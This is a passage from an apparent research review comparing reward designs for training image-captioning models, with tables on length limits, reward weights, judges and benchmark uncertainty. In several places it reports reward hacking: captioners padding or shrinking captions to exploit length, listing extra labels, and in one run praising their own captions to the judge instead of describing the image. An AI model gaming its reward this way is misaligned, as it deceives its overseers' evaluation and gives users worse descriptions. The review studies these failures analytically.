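| Decoupled normalisation | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

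With this set of rewards and weights, adding the rewards first made the captioner worse than its starting model on all three tests, while decoupling them made it better on all three. Each setting has only one result, but the differences are larger than a few points of noise could explain.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to GRPO losing fine-grained information when it adds the rewards. Unsuitable weights could also explain it. Each reward's influence on the sum depends on its spread, so correctness may have outweighed coverage, which would fit the shorter captions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both runs used equal nominal weights. One way to separate them would be to add the rewards first, as GRPO does, but divide each weight by that reward's typical spread, measured once before training. If that run did as well as c-GDPO, the benefit would come mainly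 from rebalancing the rewards.

### Why captions need a lower and an upper length limit

A language model that solves mathematical problems usually needs only an upper limit on length, because a response too short to reach the answer earns nothing for correctness. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simply gives no reward to any response over the limit. Together with changes to the training algorithm, this rule cut response length by more than 70% without reducing accuracy.

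Upper limits also suit tasks in which a model lists labels. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-R1*, trained a model to name the emotions in a video. It learned to produce long lists because extra synonyms did not lower its score and each new word might match a correct label. They therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the number of predicted labels, $a$, was greater than the number of correct ones, $b$. They tried three versions:

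$$\frac{1}{a-b+1}, \qquad \frac{b}{a}, \qquad \frac{\log b}{\log a}.$$

For six predictions and three correct labels, these multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61.

A captioner can exploit length by writing more to raise coverage or less to raise correctness. Ye and colleagues therefore set a minimum and maximum length relative to the reference caption. The ratio $\rho$ of the new caption's length to the reference's length must fall between $\tau_l$ and $\tau_u$. In the main experiments, these limits were 0.5 and 2, so a reference of 150 tokens would allow between 75 and 300. These limits adapt to each image, but they also depend on how long a caption the reference model wrote.

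They compared two ways to enforce the range. The linear penalty measures how far a caption lies outside it and subtracts a multiple of that distance from the normalised advantage:

$$d(\rho) = \max(\rho-\tau_u,\,0) + \max(\tau_l-\rho,\,0), \qquad \tilde A = A - \lambda\, d(\rho).$$

The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$. With limits of 0.5 and 2, a caption 2.5 times as long as the reference loses $0.5\lambda$. An empty caption also loses $0.5\lambda$, which is the most any caption can lose for being too short. The formula therefore penalises very long captions much more heavily than very short ones.

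The alternative is a gate on the linguistic reward:

$$\tilde R_{ling} = \begin{cases} R_{ling} & \text{if } \tau_l \le \rho \le \tau_u, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Ye and colleagues argue that a linear penalty pulls captions towards the reference length too early in training, while a gate leaves the captioner free to explore. This argument applies to a penalty on any difference from the reference length, but the penalty they tested applies only outside the range. Inside the range, it leaves the captioner as free as the gate does.

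The gate can have a strong effect when combined with decoupled normalisation. If seven of eight captions lie inside the range with linguistic grades of 0.8 and one lies outside, the outlier gets a linguistic advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. But if all eight captions lie outside the range, they all get a linguistic reward of zero, so the gate does nothing to bring them back, whereas the linear penalty would still lower all their advantages. With the gate, the update then depends only on correctness and coverage, which can still distinguish the captions. By contrast, the cut-off in *DLER* left nearly half of the problems with no reward for any response at the start of training.

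### What the length experiments found

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The last seven rows use the gate with different limits.

| Length rule | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| No length rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Linear penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
| Gate, 0 to 3 | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
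| Gate, 0.5 to 1 | 46.1 | 74.0 | −17.7 | 121 |
| Gate, 0.5 to 2 | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |
| Gate, 0.5 to 3 | 54.0 | 75.9 | −62.7 | 313 |
| Gate, 0.5 to 4 | 55.4 | 75.9 | −54.0 | 322 |
| Gate, 0.5 to 5 | 54.8 | 75.5 | −72.0 | 355 |
| Gate, 0.5 to 6 | 54.5 | 75.8 | −36.7 | 280 |

Without a length rule, captions shrank despite the coverage reward, and an upper limit alone made no real difference. Keeping the upper limit at 3 and adding a lower limit of 0.5 increased the average length from 80 to 313 tokens and raised DCScore by almost 15 points. Once very short captions lost their linguistic reward, adding detail apparently earned more reward than leaving it out.

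Raising the upper limit from 1 to 2 improved DCScore by 5.9 points and CaptionQA by 1.3, while CapArena hardly changed. Raising it from 2 to 3 added another 110 tokens but improved DCScore by only 2.0 points and CaptionQA by 0.6, so the extra text added little information that these tests could detect. The judge's CapArena score also fell from −19.0 to −62.7, which, if there were no draws, means the share of comparisons won fell from about 40% to 19%.

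The pattern is less regular at higher limits. With a limit of 6, captions averaged 280 tokens and scored −36.7 on CapArena, better than with limits of 3, 4 or 5. A limit this high probably has little effect on most captions, and chance differences between training runs may matter more. These results support an upper limit of around 2 for this captioner and these references, but they don't identify a precise optimum.

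The gate's advantage over the linear penalty also depends on who uses the captions. With limits of 0.5 and 2, the gate scored 2.6 points higher on CaptionQA and 14 points higher on CapArena. The linear penalty matched the gate's DCScore with captions less than half as long, which could suit someone who listens to captions read aloud.

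## What trade-offs remain when several rewards are used together?

Training on several rewards can move a captioner along a trade-off, so that one quality rises while another falls, or it can improve every quality at once. Among the kitchen captions, A and C lie on a trade-off because A is more accurate and C covers more. A caption that scored 0.9 for both correctness and coverage would be better on both than caption B, which scores 0.75 and 0.8. The total reward can rise in either case, so each quality must be measured separately to distinguish the two.

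### Removing one reward at a time

In the most informative experiment, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all three BalCapRL rewards with equal weights, then repeated the training three times, leaving out a different reward each time.

| Rewards used | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
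| No linguistic reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No correctness reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |

With all three rewards, the captioner did better than its starting model on every test, but its captions were about 55% longer. This is good evidence of an all-round improvement, although, as with CapRL, DCScore could have risen despite a small loss of correctness.

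Leaving out the linguistic reward raised DCScore and CaptionQA by a little over one point each. By those two measures alone, the resulting captioner would be the best in the table. But its CapArena score was 39 points lower. Assuming no draws, it won about 25% of its comparisons instead of 44%, which is fewer than before any training.

However, setting the linguistic weight to zero in that run also switched off the length gate, which acts through the linguistic reward. One of the length experiments helps to separate the two effects. Captions shrank to 81 tokens with the linguistic grade but no gate, and grew to 375 with neither. The grade therefore seems to favour short captions strongly, which fits its instructions to penalise repetition and overloaded sentences. The gate's lower limit keeps captions from becoming too short. The fall on CapArena probably reflects both clumsier prose and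 greater length.

Without the correctness reward, DCScore dropped below its starting value, but CaptionQA kept most of its gain and CapArena, which GPT-4o judges, barely moved. The captioner could still earn reward by matching the GPT-5-mini reference and writing well, and no reward directly penalized false claims. In this setup, removing the correctness reward did far less damage than keeping it without the pointing rule. Without that rule, the reward accepted empty remarks, and CaptionQA fell to 63.5 and CapArena to −85.7.

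### Why the coverage reward could be dropped

Removing the coverage reward did almost no harm. DCScore and CaptionQA fell by 0.2 and 0.1 points, and captions became a quarter shorter. CapArena fell by 7 points, but two results for what appears to be the same full model differ by about as much. These changes are smaller than one would expect, because a correctness reward favours very short captions.

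The length gate is the likely reason. Its lower limit forces the captioner to keep writing, and the pointing rule stops it from filling the space with remarks about atmosphere. The captioner is left to add true statements about visible things, most of which also increase coverage. The length of the reference still influences the caption, even when the reference's content earns no reward.

DCScore may understate what was lost, because a captioner that described the socket instead of the kettle could score just as well. The coverage part of b-CapScore would be more sensitive to that substitution.

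A coverage reward can also make captions worse when the references are poor. In another run, Ye and colleagues replaced the GPT-5-mini references with the dataset's original captions, which were written by GPT-4V, an older model. DCScore fell to 46.8 and CaptionQA to 73.6, both lower than with no coverage reward. Captions in the two runs had the same average length, 152 tokens, so length does not explain the difference. The older references also changed the limits of the gate, but the simpler explanation is that the captioner was rewarded for matching weaker descriptions.

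### How much weight correctness needs

Ye and colleagues also varied the weight on correctness while keeping the other two weights at 0.3. Their method normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch, so only the weights' proportions matter. The second column therefore gives the correctness weight as a share of the total.

| Weight on correctness | Share of total weight | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
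|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 52.8 | 74.9 | −5.8 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 52.1 | 75.3 | −10.0 |

Raising the weight of the correctness reward from 0 to 0.1 improved all three scores, and DCScore by almost 10 points. Further increases changed the results little. The paper describes trade-offs between the benchmarks at higher weights, and of the four non-zero weights, 0.1 does give the best CapArena score and the lowest DCScore. But those four CapArena scores span only 8 points, only slightly more than the gap between the two results for the full model. For this captioner, having a correctness reward mattered much more than its exact weight.

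The team used 0.1 in its main experiments because it gave better results. The sweep uses the same three benchmarks as the main comparison, so part of the lead on CapArena below may come from choosing a setting that scored well by chance.

### Completeness and correctness in CCCaption

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with their question-answering reward alone, their correctness reward alone, and both together. They tested the captions on ChartQA and OCRBench, using question answering and their claim-level hallucination test, where a higher score means fewer false claims.

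| Rewards used | ChartQA: questions answered | ChartQA: hallucination test | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Completeness only | 74.56 | 65.84 | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Correctness only | 71.60 | 68.11 | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 75.12 | 66.72 | 55.34 | 83.09 |

The captioner rewarded only for correctness had the best hallucination scores of the four, but its question-answering score on OCRBench fell by almost 10 points. A captioner that leaves out text it cannot read confidently would produce this pattern. Question-answering scores on charts did not fall.

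The completeness-only result on OCRBench is harder to explain. That captioner was trained on answering questions, yet its readers' score fell from 50.16 to 47.90. With both rewards, the score was 55.34, higher than with either reward alone. If the rewards simply worked against each other, training on both should have produced a score between the two single-reward results.

The two qualities may support each other when a captioner reads text. A misread price or street name misinforms the reader, so transcribing more text less carefully can make captions both less accurate and less useful. A correctness reward would discourage misreadings, while the completeness reward would keep the captioner from leaving the text out. The slightly lower hallucination score after completeness-only training fits this explanation, but part of the pattern could be due to chance, because the experiment has one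 result per setting and covers two datasets.

The full CCCaption-2B captioner improved on its starting model in all three of the paper's evaluations. Its average question-answering score over nine datasets rose from 50.05 to 52.80, and its score on a version of CapArena judged by Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 41.39 to 46.39. The average hallucination score improved only from 70.19 to 70.57. More than half of that gain came from ChartQA, and the average gain on the other eight datasets was 0.16. The paper's claim that the method significantly reduces hallucinations is therefore too strong, though the captions became more useful with no general loss of accuracy.

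CCCaption-2B also scored higher than CapRL-3B on all three evaluations, but it started from a newer and better model. Before any training, its starting model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was more than 4 points ahead of CapRL's on question answering. CapRL then gained 5.3 points over its starting model, while CCCaption gained 2.8, so the comparison doesn't show that CCCaption has the better reward for usefulness.

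### Fewer false claims or fewer missing facts

A simpler experiment isolates the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) first used CHAIR as the reward. Object recall fell from 71.3% to 20.6% because the captioner named fewer objects. When the reward was instead a joint score for precision and recall, recall was 70.2% and the share of invented objects fell from 25.8% to 6.8%. Precision therefore rose by 19 points while recall fell by about one, so there was almost no trade-off on these two measures.

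Both measures cover only objects, though. In one published example, the caption changes from "a pair of zebras playfully fighting" to "several zebras" that are "interacting with each other". The object reward scores the two equally, although the second is less specific about the number of animals and what they are doing. A single selected example can't show how common this is, but it illustrates how a captioner can improve on every quality its reward measures while getting worse at something the reward leaves out.

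*ClaimDiff-RL* covers many more kinds of detail, and its severity weights work as a dial between the two faults. The judge gives errors of style level 1, omissions level 2 and false claims level 3. The earlier example of the kettle's colour showed how these weights decide whether a detail is worth guessing. In general, with weights $w_2$ for an omission and $w_3$ for a false claim, naming a detail pays when its probability $p$ of being right satisfies

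$$p > 1 - \frac{w_2}{w_3}.$$

The second column of the table uses this formula, which is inferred from the reward and does not come from the paper. The counts are averages per caption over 160 images, for the relative reward without the hedging penalty.

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Confidence needed to name a detail | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Above 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
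| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | Above 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | Above 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, a wrong guess is penalized no more than an omission, so any guess is worth making. Raising the penalty for false claims removed roughly two of them for each extra missing fact. None of the three captioners has both fewer false claims and fewer omissions than another, which makes this the clearest trade-off in the captioning experiments. The team chose the middle setting, whose captions averaged 0.52 more errors than Gemini's on a separate set of 3,000 images, compared with 0.92 for equal weights and 0.86 for the strongest penalty.

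The choice between the project's two rewards has a similar effect. During training, the relative reward kept missing facts low, while the actor-only reward steadily reduced false claims without a large rise in missing facts. The Capability benchmark gives a more complete comparison.

| Kind of detail | Before reinforcement learning | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 49.8 | 45.6 |
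| Spatial relations | 57.9 | 64.2 | 59.0 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Object category | 81.2 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Colour | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Text in the image | 95.4 | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Style | 88.6 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Character identity | 44.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Average | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.3 |

The relative reward improved six of the nine kinds of detail and lowered two slightly. It raised counting by almost 6 points, whereas rewards based on a judge's overall score had caused their largest losses there. On counting, spatial relations and scene, the captioner outscored Gemini 3 Pro, which had written its training captions and judged its rollouts. The team kept the vision part of the model frozen, so the captioner must have learned to make better use of visual information it already had. The actor-only reward left the average almost unchanged, with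 gains in some kinds of detail and losses in others.

These results come from captioners at step 200 of training. The team stopped there for every reward because performance degraded with further training, and the team acknowledges that splitting a reward into claims does not eliminate reward hacking. The balance a reward achieves at one point in training may not hold with more optimisation.

### BalCapRL against FeedQuill, CapRL and RubiCap

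Comparisons between finished systems are less controlled, because the systems differ in training images, judges and settings as well as rewards, but they do show the results a developer would get from each system. Ye and colleagues tested BalCapRL on three starting models, weighting correctness at 0.1 and each of the other rewards at 0.3.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens | b-CapScore |
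|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | −94.0 | 74 | 26.9 |
| with FeedQuill | 34.5 | – | – | – | – |
| with BalCapRL | 36.6 | 55.4 | −65.0 | 124 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 | 46.2 |
| with CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 | 47.4 |
| with RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 | 46.8 |
| with BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 | 51.1 |
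| with RubiCap | 50.5 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 176 | 53.9 |
| with BalCapRL | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 192 | 58.7 |

BalCapRL improved all three starting models on every test. The trained 3B captioner matched the untrained 7B model on CaptionQA and beat it on DCScore, but still trailed it on CapArena. Captions also became between a third and two thirds longer, which is a drawback for readers who want a short description.

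The FeedQuill score comes from the method's own paper because its trained model isn't public. That paper reports 24.5 for the untrained LLaVA, while Ye and colleagues measured 23.0, so the two test setups differ slightly. FeedQuill gained 10.0 points and BalCapRL gained 13.6, each relative to the starting score in its own paper.

CapRL still scores 7.6 points higher than BalCapRL on CaptionQA. Its captions are more than twice as long, but length cannot fully explain the gap. The BalCapRL variant without a linguistic reward wrote captions of 375 tokens, nearly as long as CapRL's 403, and had almost the same CapArena score as CapRL. It reached only 76.3 on CaptionQA, though its DCScore was almost 5 points higher than CapRL's. Training directly on questions seems to teach a captioner to include the details that questions tend to be about. CapRL remains the better choice of the two when the captions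 are mainly meant for a language model to answer questions from.

RubiCap gained much less in this comparison than in its original paper. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) base each image's rubric on descriptions by five vision-language models and treat a detail as accurate if at least three mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes weighted criteria for whatever the captioner missed or got wrong. They report win-rate improvements of 20.8% and 14.4% for the 7B version in direct comparisons with its starting model. Their test images came from the two collections they used for training, which may help explain why the gains on CapArena's own images were smaller. They also make a different claim about CaptionQA, that RubiCap-3B beats 7B models under strict length limits, where choosing the most important details matters more.

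A reward can also make captions worse in every respect, without favouring one quality over another. This happened in one run from the same project. A judge scored each caption from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a reference, and the smaller captioners learned to praise their own captions instead of describing the image. The 3B version won only 7.8% of comparisons with its starting model.

The printed examples also show errors that rebalancing did not remove. For the photograph of the statue, BalCapRL's caption repeats CapRL's mistake of describing the stone hand as gloved, and RubiCap's caption says the hand belongs to a living person. The starting model did not mention the hand. All three models trained with different rewards mention it and get it wrong, which suggests that the errors come from weak vision more than from any one reward.

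A stronger model can do better on all the tests without writing more. Ye and colleagues tested four proprietary models in May 2026.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens | b-CapScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 78.7 | 10.3 | 83 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 59.9 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 197 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 89.2 | 82.2 | 220 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 362 | 73.0 |

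Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote captions about as long as those of the 7B BalCapRL captioner and scored higher on every test, by more than 50 points on CapArena. The trade-offs in the training experiments are therefore limits of a particular captioner, not of captioning in general. Even among the strongest models, longer captions brought little improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 142 more tokens per caption than GPT-5.4 but scored only about one point higher on DCScore and on CaptionQA, and slightly lower on CapArena. The 7B BalCapRL captioner beat GPT-4o on the three older tests with captions more than twice as long, but led by only 2.6 points on the combined b-CapScore.

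BalCapRL's gains also require extra computing. Its judge has to grade every rollout, or roughly 720,000 captions at eight rollouts for each of about 90,000 images. Training the 3B captioner took about 37 hours on a machine with eight B200 graphics processors, in addition to the computing used by the judge.

### Effects on general visual ability

Training a vision-language model on captions can make it worse at other tasks. Ye and colleagues measured this with the ten vision benchmarks they also used to test CapRL. For comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to imitate the reference captions that BalCapRL uses.

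| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.6 |
| After imitation of the reference captions | 69.8 |
| RubiCap-3B | 70.7 |
| CapRL-3B | 72.3 |
| BalCapRL-3B | 72.7 |

Imitation lowered scores the most, by about 7 and 12 points on two of the ten benchmarks. BalCapRL lowered no benchmark score by more than 0.3 points. RubiCap's result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim that their method causes less forgetting than imitation, but the model still ended almost 2 points below its starting score.

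Ye and colleagues suggest that unbalanced rewards may have caused the losses in RubiCap and CapRL, but the training images could also be responsible. CapRL trained on many charts and documents, and it gained on two benchmarks while losing on two others. Running the same ten benchmarks on the captioners from the reward-removal experiment would be a fairer test of whether balance matters, because those captioners share a starting model and training images.

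The five benchmarks in *ClaimDiff-RL* also point to imitation as the main cause of lost ability.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-32B | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9 |
| Imitation | 58.2 |
| Imitation, then a judge's overall score with a reference | 61.3 |
| Imitation, then a judge's overall score without a reference | 60.1 |
| Imitation, then the relative reward | 63.5 |
| Imitation, then the actor-only reward | 60.7 |
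| Actor-only reward, without imitation first | 67.5 |

Every form of reinforcement learning recovered some of what was lost during imitation, and the relative reward recovered the most. The paper reports that the overall scores recovered less, but the overall score with a reference did slightly better than the actor-only reward, so the recovery isn't specific to rewards based on claims. None of the captioners that began with imitation got back to the original 66.9.

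Skipping imitation avoided the loss and slightly raised the average, but the model's captions contained more invented details than those of the model that first imitated Gemini's captions and then trained on the same reward. A developer using this method still has to choose between reducing false claims and preserving the model's other abilities.

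## How far do the results depend on the judge and the benchmark?

Two research groups tested CapRL-3B on CapArena, the test of preference between whole captions, and got opposite results. Ye and colleagues found that it did worse than its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while Tang and colleagues found that it did much better. Assuming there were no draws, CapRL-3B won about 25% of its comparisons in the first test and 59% in the second.

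### Why the two CapArena results differ

| | Ye and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −34.0 | −6.9 |
| Score of CapRL-3B | −50.6 | 17.6 |
| Judge | Not stated (standard: GPT-4o) | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Opponents | Not stated (standard: GPT-4o, CogVLM2-19B, MiniCPM-8B) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CogVLM2-19B, MiniCPM-8B |
| Does the judge see a human reference? | Not stated (standard: yes) | Not stated |
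| Instruction to the captioner | Not stated | Not stated |
| Limit on caption length | Not stated | Not stated |

Ye and colleagues probably used the standard version, because their figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B (a score of −94.0 and an average of 74 tokens) match those on the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues published.

The change of opponent does not explain the reversal. In the test by Tang and colleagues, CapRL-3B scored higher than its starting model against every opponent, by 27 points against Claude, 30 against CogVLM2 and 17 against MiniCPM. Without Claude, the average gain would still be about 23 points.

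The judge is a more likely cause. On the public leaderboard, the older model LLaVA-1.6-34B scores −53.5 against CogVLM2 and −57.0 against MiniCPM. Tang and colleagues report −26.9 and −4.2 for the same comparisons. The new judge may explain these differences of 27 and 53 points, but the instructions or the use of references may also have changed.

Qwen3-VL-32B may favor long captions more than GPT-4o does, but length can't explain every difference between their scores. LLaVA-1.6-34B averages only 125 tokens on the leaderboard, so its score must have risen for some other reason. The standard judge also doesn't always give long captions low scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 31 with an average of 417 tokens, slightly more than CapRL-3B's 403, while a Hunyuan model with 354 tokens scores −26. These models also differ in accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Isolating it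 would require giving both judges longer and shorter versions of the same caption with the same facts, which neither paper does.

The instruction given to the captioner can also affect its score. GPT-4o scores 44.0 on the leaderboard, with captions of 116 tokens, but 10.3 in Ye and colleagues' test, with captions of 83 tokens. They may have used a different version of the model or a different instruction. CapRL-3B's score could be just as sensitive to the instruction, especially if only one group used the instruction from its training.

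A length limit is another possible cause. Both CapRL-3B captions that Ye and colleagues print break off mid-sentence, one with the note "(truncated)". They may have shortened the captions for printing. But if a token limit cut the captions off during testing, the judge compared unfinished captions with finished ones and may have scored the unfinished ones lower as a result.

A judge from the Qwen family might also favour captions by Qwen models. Such a bias would not easily explain why CapRL-3B beat its starting model, since both are Qwen models. The bias is a bigger concern for CCCaption-2B, because Qwen3-VL-32B belongs to the same family as its starting model and helped write its training questions. Even before training, the 2B starting model scored 32.5 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a surprisingly large lead for such a small model.

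The papers don't give enough detail to settle the matter, but a cheap experiment could. Researchers could generate one set of captions from each model and have both judges compare the same pairs under the same instructions. According to Cheng and colleagues, a standard test costs about $4. For now, there is only weak evidence that people would like CapRL's captions less than those of its starting model. Even b-CapScore, which Ye and colleagues designed, puts CapRL-3B slightly ahead.

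### When training and testing share a model

A test can overlap with a reward by measuring the same thing or by using the same model. CapRL's reward overlaps with CaptionQA mainly in the first way, and CaptionQA is the only test in Ye and colleagues' main comparison on which CapRL beats the other 3B captioners. OpenAI models wrote CaptionQA's questions and a Qwen model wrote CapRL's, so the captioner did not simply learn one question writer's habits. But both use a Qwen2.5 model as the reader. Testing with a reader from another model family would show whether the captions are equally useful to other models.

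*ClaimDiff-RL* uses one model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the captions for the imitation stage and the references for reinforcement learning, judge the rollouts, and count the errors in the finished captions. If Gemini regularly misses a certain kind of mistake, the captioner can learn to make that mistake without losing reward, and the final count will miss it too.

Three experts reviewed about 300 of the false claims and missing facts that Gemini had labelled and found 87% of the labels correct. This check can reveal false alarms, but it reveals little about errors that Gemini missed. The project also compared Gemini's counts for individual captions with those of GPT-5.2. The rank correlation was 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts, where 1 would mean that both judges ranked the captions identically.

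*ClaimDiff-RL* concludes that its main findings are not an artifact of a single judge. The correlations support this only partly, because they are modest and do not show whether GPT-5.2 would rank the rewards in the same order. Judges may agree better on averages over many captions than on single counts, as GPT-4o and human voters do in CapArena. Still, the weaker agreement on missing facts is a problem, because the paper's central claim is that some rewards make captioners leave things out.

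Two other results support that claim. Captions became much shorter when the reward was a judge's overall score, and measuring length does not require a judge. Scores on the separate Capability benchmark also fell. The comparison with Gemini's captions is less reliable, because Gemini counted the errors in both sets of captions and might be more lenient towards text like its own.

BalCapRL used OpenAI models throughout, with GPT-5-mini writing the references, GPT-4o-mini judging the training captions, and GPT-5.4 judging captions for b-CapScore under nearly the same instructions. In the other tests, GPT-4o checks claims for DCScore and is the standard judge for CapArena, and OpenAI models wrote the questions for CaptionQA. A preference shared by these models could therefore raise all four scores.

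As the judge for b-CapScore, GPT-5.4 showed no obvious preference for OpenAI's captions. It gave its own captions 70.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 73.0. A shared preference for a particular kind of sentence or detail would be harder to detect.

The training instructions create a further overlap by letting the judge verify a claim "against the ground truth caption OR examine the image directly". GPT-5-mini wrote the "ground truth" caption, so an invented detail that appears in both that caption and the one being judged could pass without the judge looking at the image. The instructions for b-CapScore are stricter and make the image the main source of truth.

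### Changing the judge or the references

Ye and colleagues tested how much BalCapRL depends on its training judge by repeating the training with two stronger models.

| Captioner | Training judge | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None (before training) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| 3B | GPT-4o-mini | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| 3B | GPT-5-mini | 50.9 | 75.4 | −6.3 | 186 |
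| 3B | GPT-5.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | −5.2 | 163 |
| 7B | None (before training) | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
| 7B | GPT-4o-mini | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 192 |
| 7B | GPT-5-mini | 52.2 | 80.8 | 35.3 | 191 |
| 7B | GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 81.1 | 41.7 | 172 |

The choice of judge hardly mattered for the 3B captioner. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the 7B captioner gained 2 points on CaptionQA and 13 on CapArena, and its captions became shorter. Perhaps the larger captioner's captions more often differ in ways that only a stronger judge can assess correctly.

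The experiment shows that BalCapRL does not rely on the quirks of GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't show what would happen with a judge from Google or Alibaba, which might have different weaknesses. The table also omits b-CapScore, so it doesn't show how much a captioner gains on that test when GPT-5.4 is the judge in both training and evaluation.

The references seem to matter more than the judge, at least for the 3B captioner. Switching judges changed its DCScore by 0.1, while using the older GPT-4V references lowered it by 5.2. The two experiments used different reward weights, but the gap between these effects is large. Repeating the method with weaker references could therefore produce much smaller gains, even with the same judge.

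### How much of a difference could be chance?

Cheng and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their human ranking by recalculating it 1,000 times from resampled votes. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report repeated training runs or confidence intervals.

Part of it comes from the limited number of comparisons, 600 in CapArena. If $m$ is the average result per comparison, from −1 to +1, and $d$ is the share of comparisons that are not draws, the standard error on the scale from −100 to +100 is

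$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{d-m^2}{600}}.$$

With no draws and a score near zero, the standard error is about 4 points, so the 95% margin is roughly 8 points either way. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 11 points if their errors are independent, but it is probably smaller in practice because the captioners describe the same images.

The 7B BalCapRL captioner's 5.8-point lead over RubiCap on CapArena is therefore too small to be convincing by itself, although BalCapRL also leads on the other tests. But the conflicting results for CapRL-3B are probably both real under their own test conditions, since its loss to its starting model in one test is about three standard errors and its gain in the other is more than four.

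The judge is a second source of uncertainty. Ye and colleagues list what appears to be the same captioner with a CapArena score of −12.0 in one table and −19.0 in another. Its DCScore of 52.0 and average length of 203 tokens are identical in both, which suggests that they trained the captioner once and tested it twice. If so, the gap comes from the judge's decisions or from newly sampled captions. A change from win to loss in 21 of the 600 comparisons would be enough to produce it.

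Training adds a third source of variation, since two runs with the same settings can produce different captioners. The experiments with the length limit may show how large this effect is. When Ye and colleagues raised the upper limit over four runs from 3 to 6 times the reference length, the CapArena scores rose and fell irregularly. The final jump of 35 points is far too large to be explained by sampling noise from 600 comparisons. Across these runs, DCScore varied by only 1.4 points and CaptionQA by 0.4. When the limit is loose, small differences in training may lead to quite different writing styles, even though the captions contain about the same amount of information.

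The judge experiments suggest that training is steadier with the stricter limit of 2. The three 3B runs used different judges, so they are not exact repeats, but their CapArena scores were within 2.5 points of each other. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain BalCapRL's gain of about 30 points over its 3B starting model, though it could easily explain a gap of a few points between runs with different reward weights.

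The error counts in *ClaimDiff-RL* come from only 160 images, and its main tables give no confidence intervals. If the counts vary about as much as independent random events, the standard error of a difference between two settings is around 0.1 to 0.15 errors per caption. The drop from 2.18 to 1.60 false claims, when the penalty for them first increased, is nearly four standard errors. The next rise in missing facts, from 0.76 to 0.92, is only about one and a half. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore good, but it's uncertain exactly how much the strongest penalty increases missing facts.

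### What human readers would prefer

People have evaluated few of these trained captioners. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report human ratings of their captions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the experts checked the judge's labels rather than choosing which caption they preferred to read.

Cheng and colleagues collected the human votes in CapArena before CapRL, CCCaption or BalCapRL existed, so the votes don't cover those systems. A judge that agrees with those votes may not agree as well with human votes on captioners trained to score well with a similar judge.

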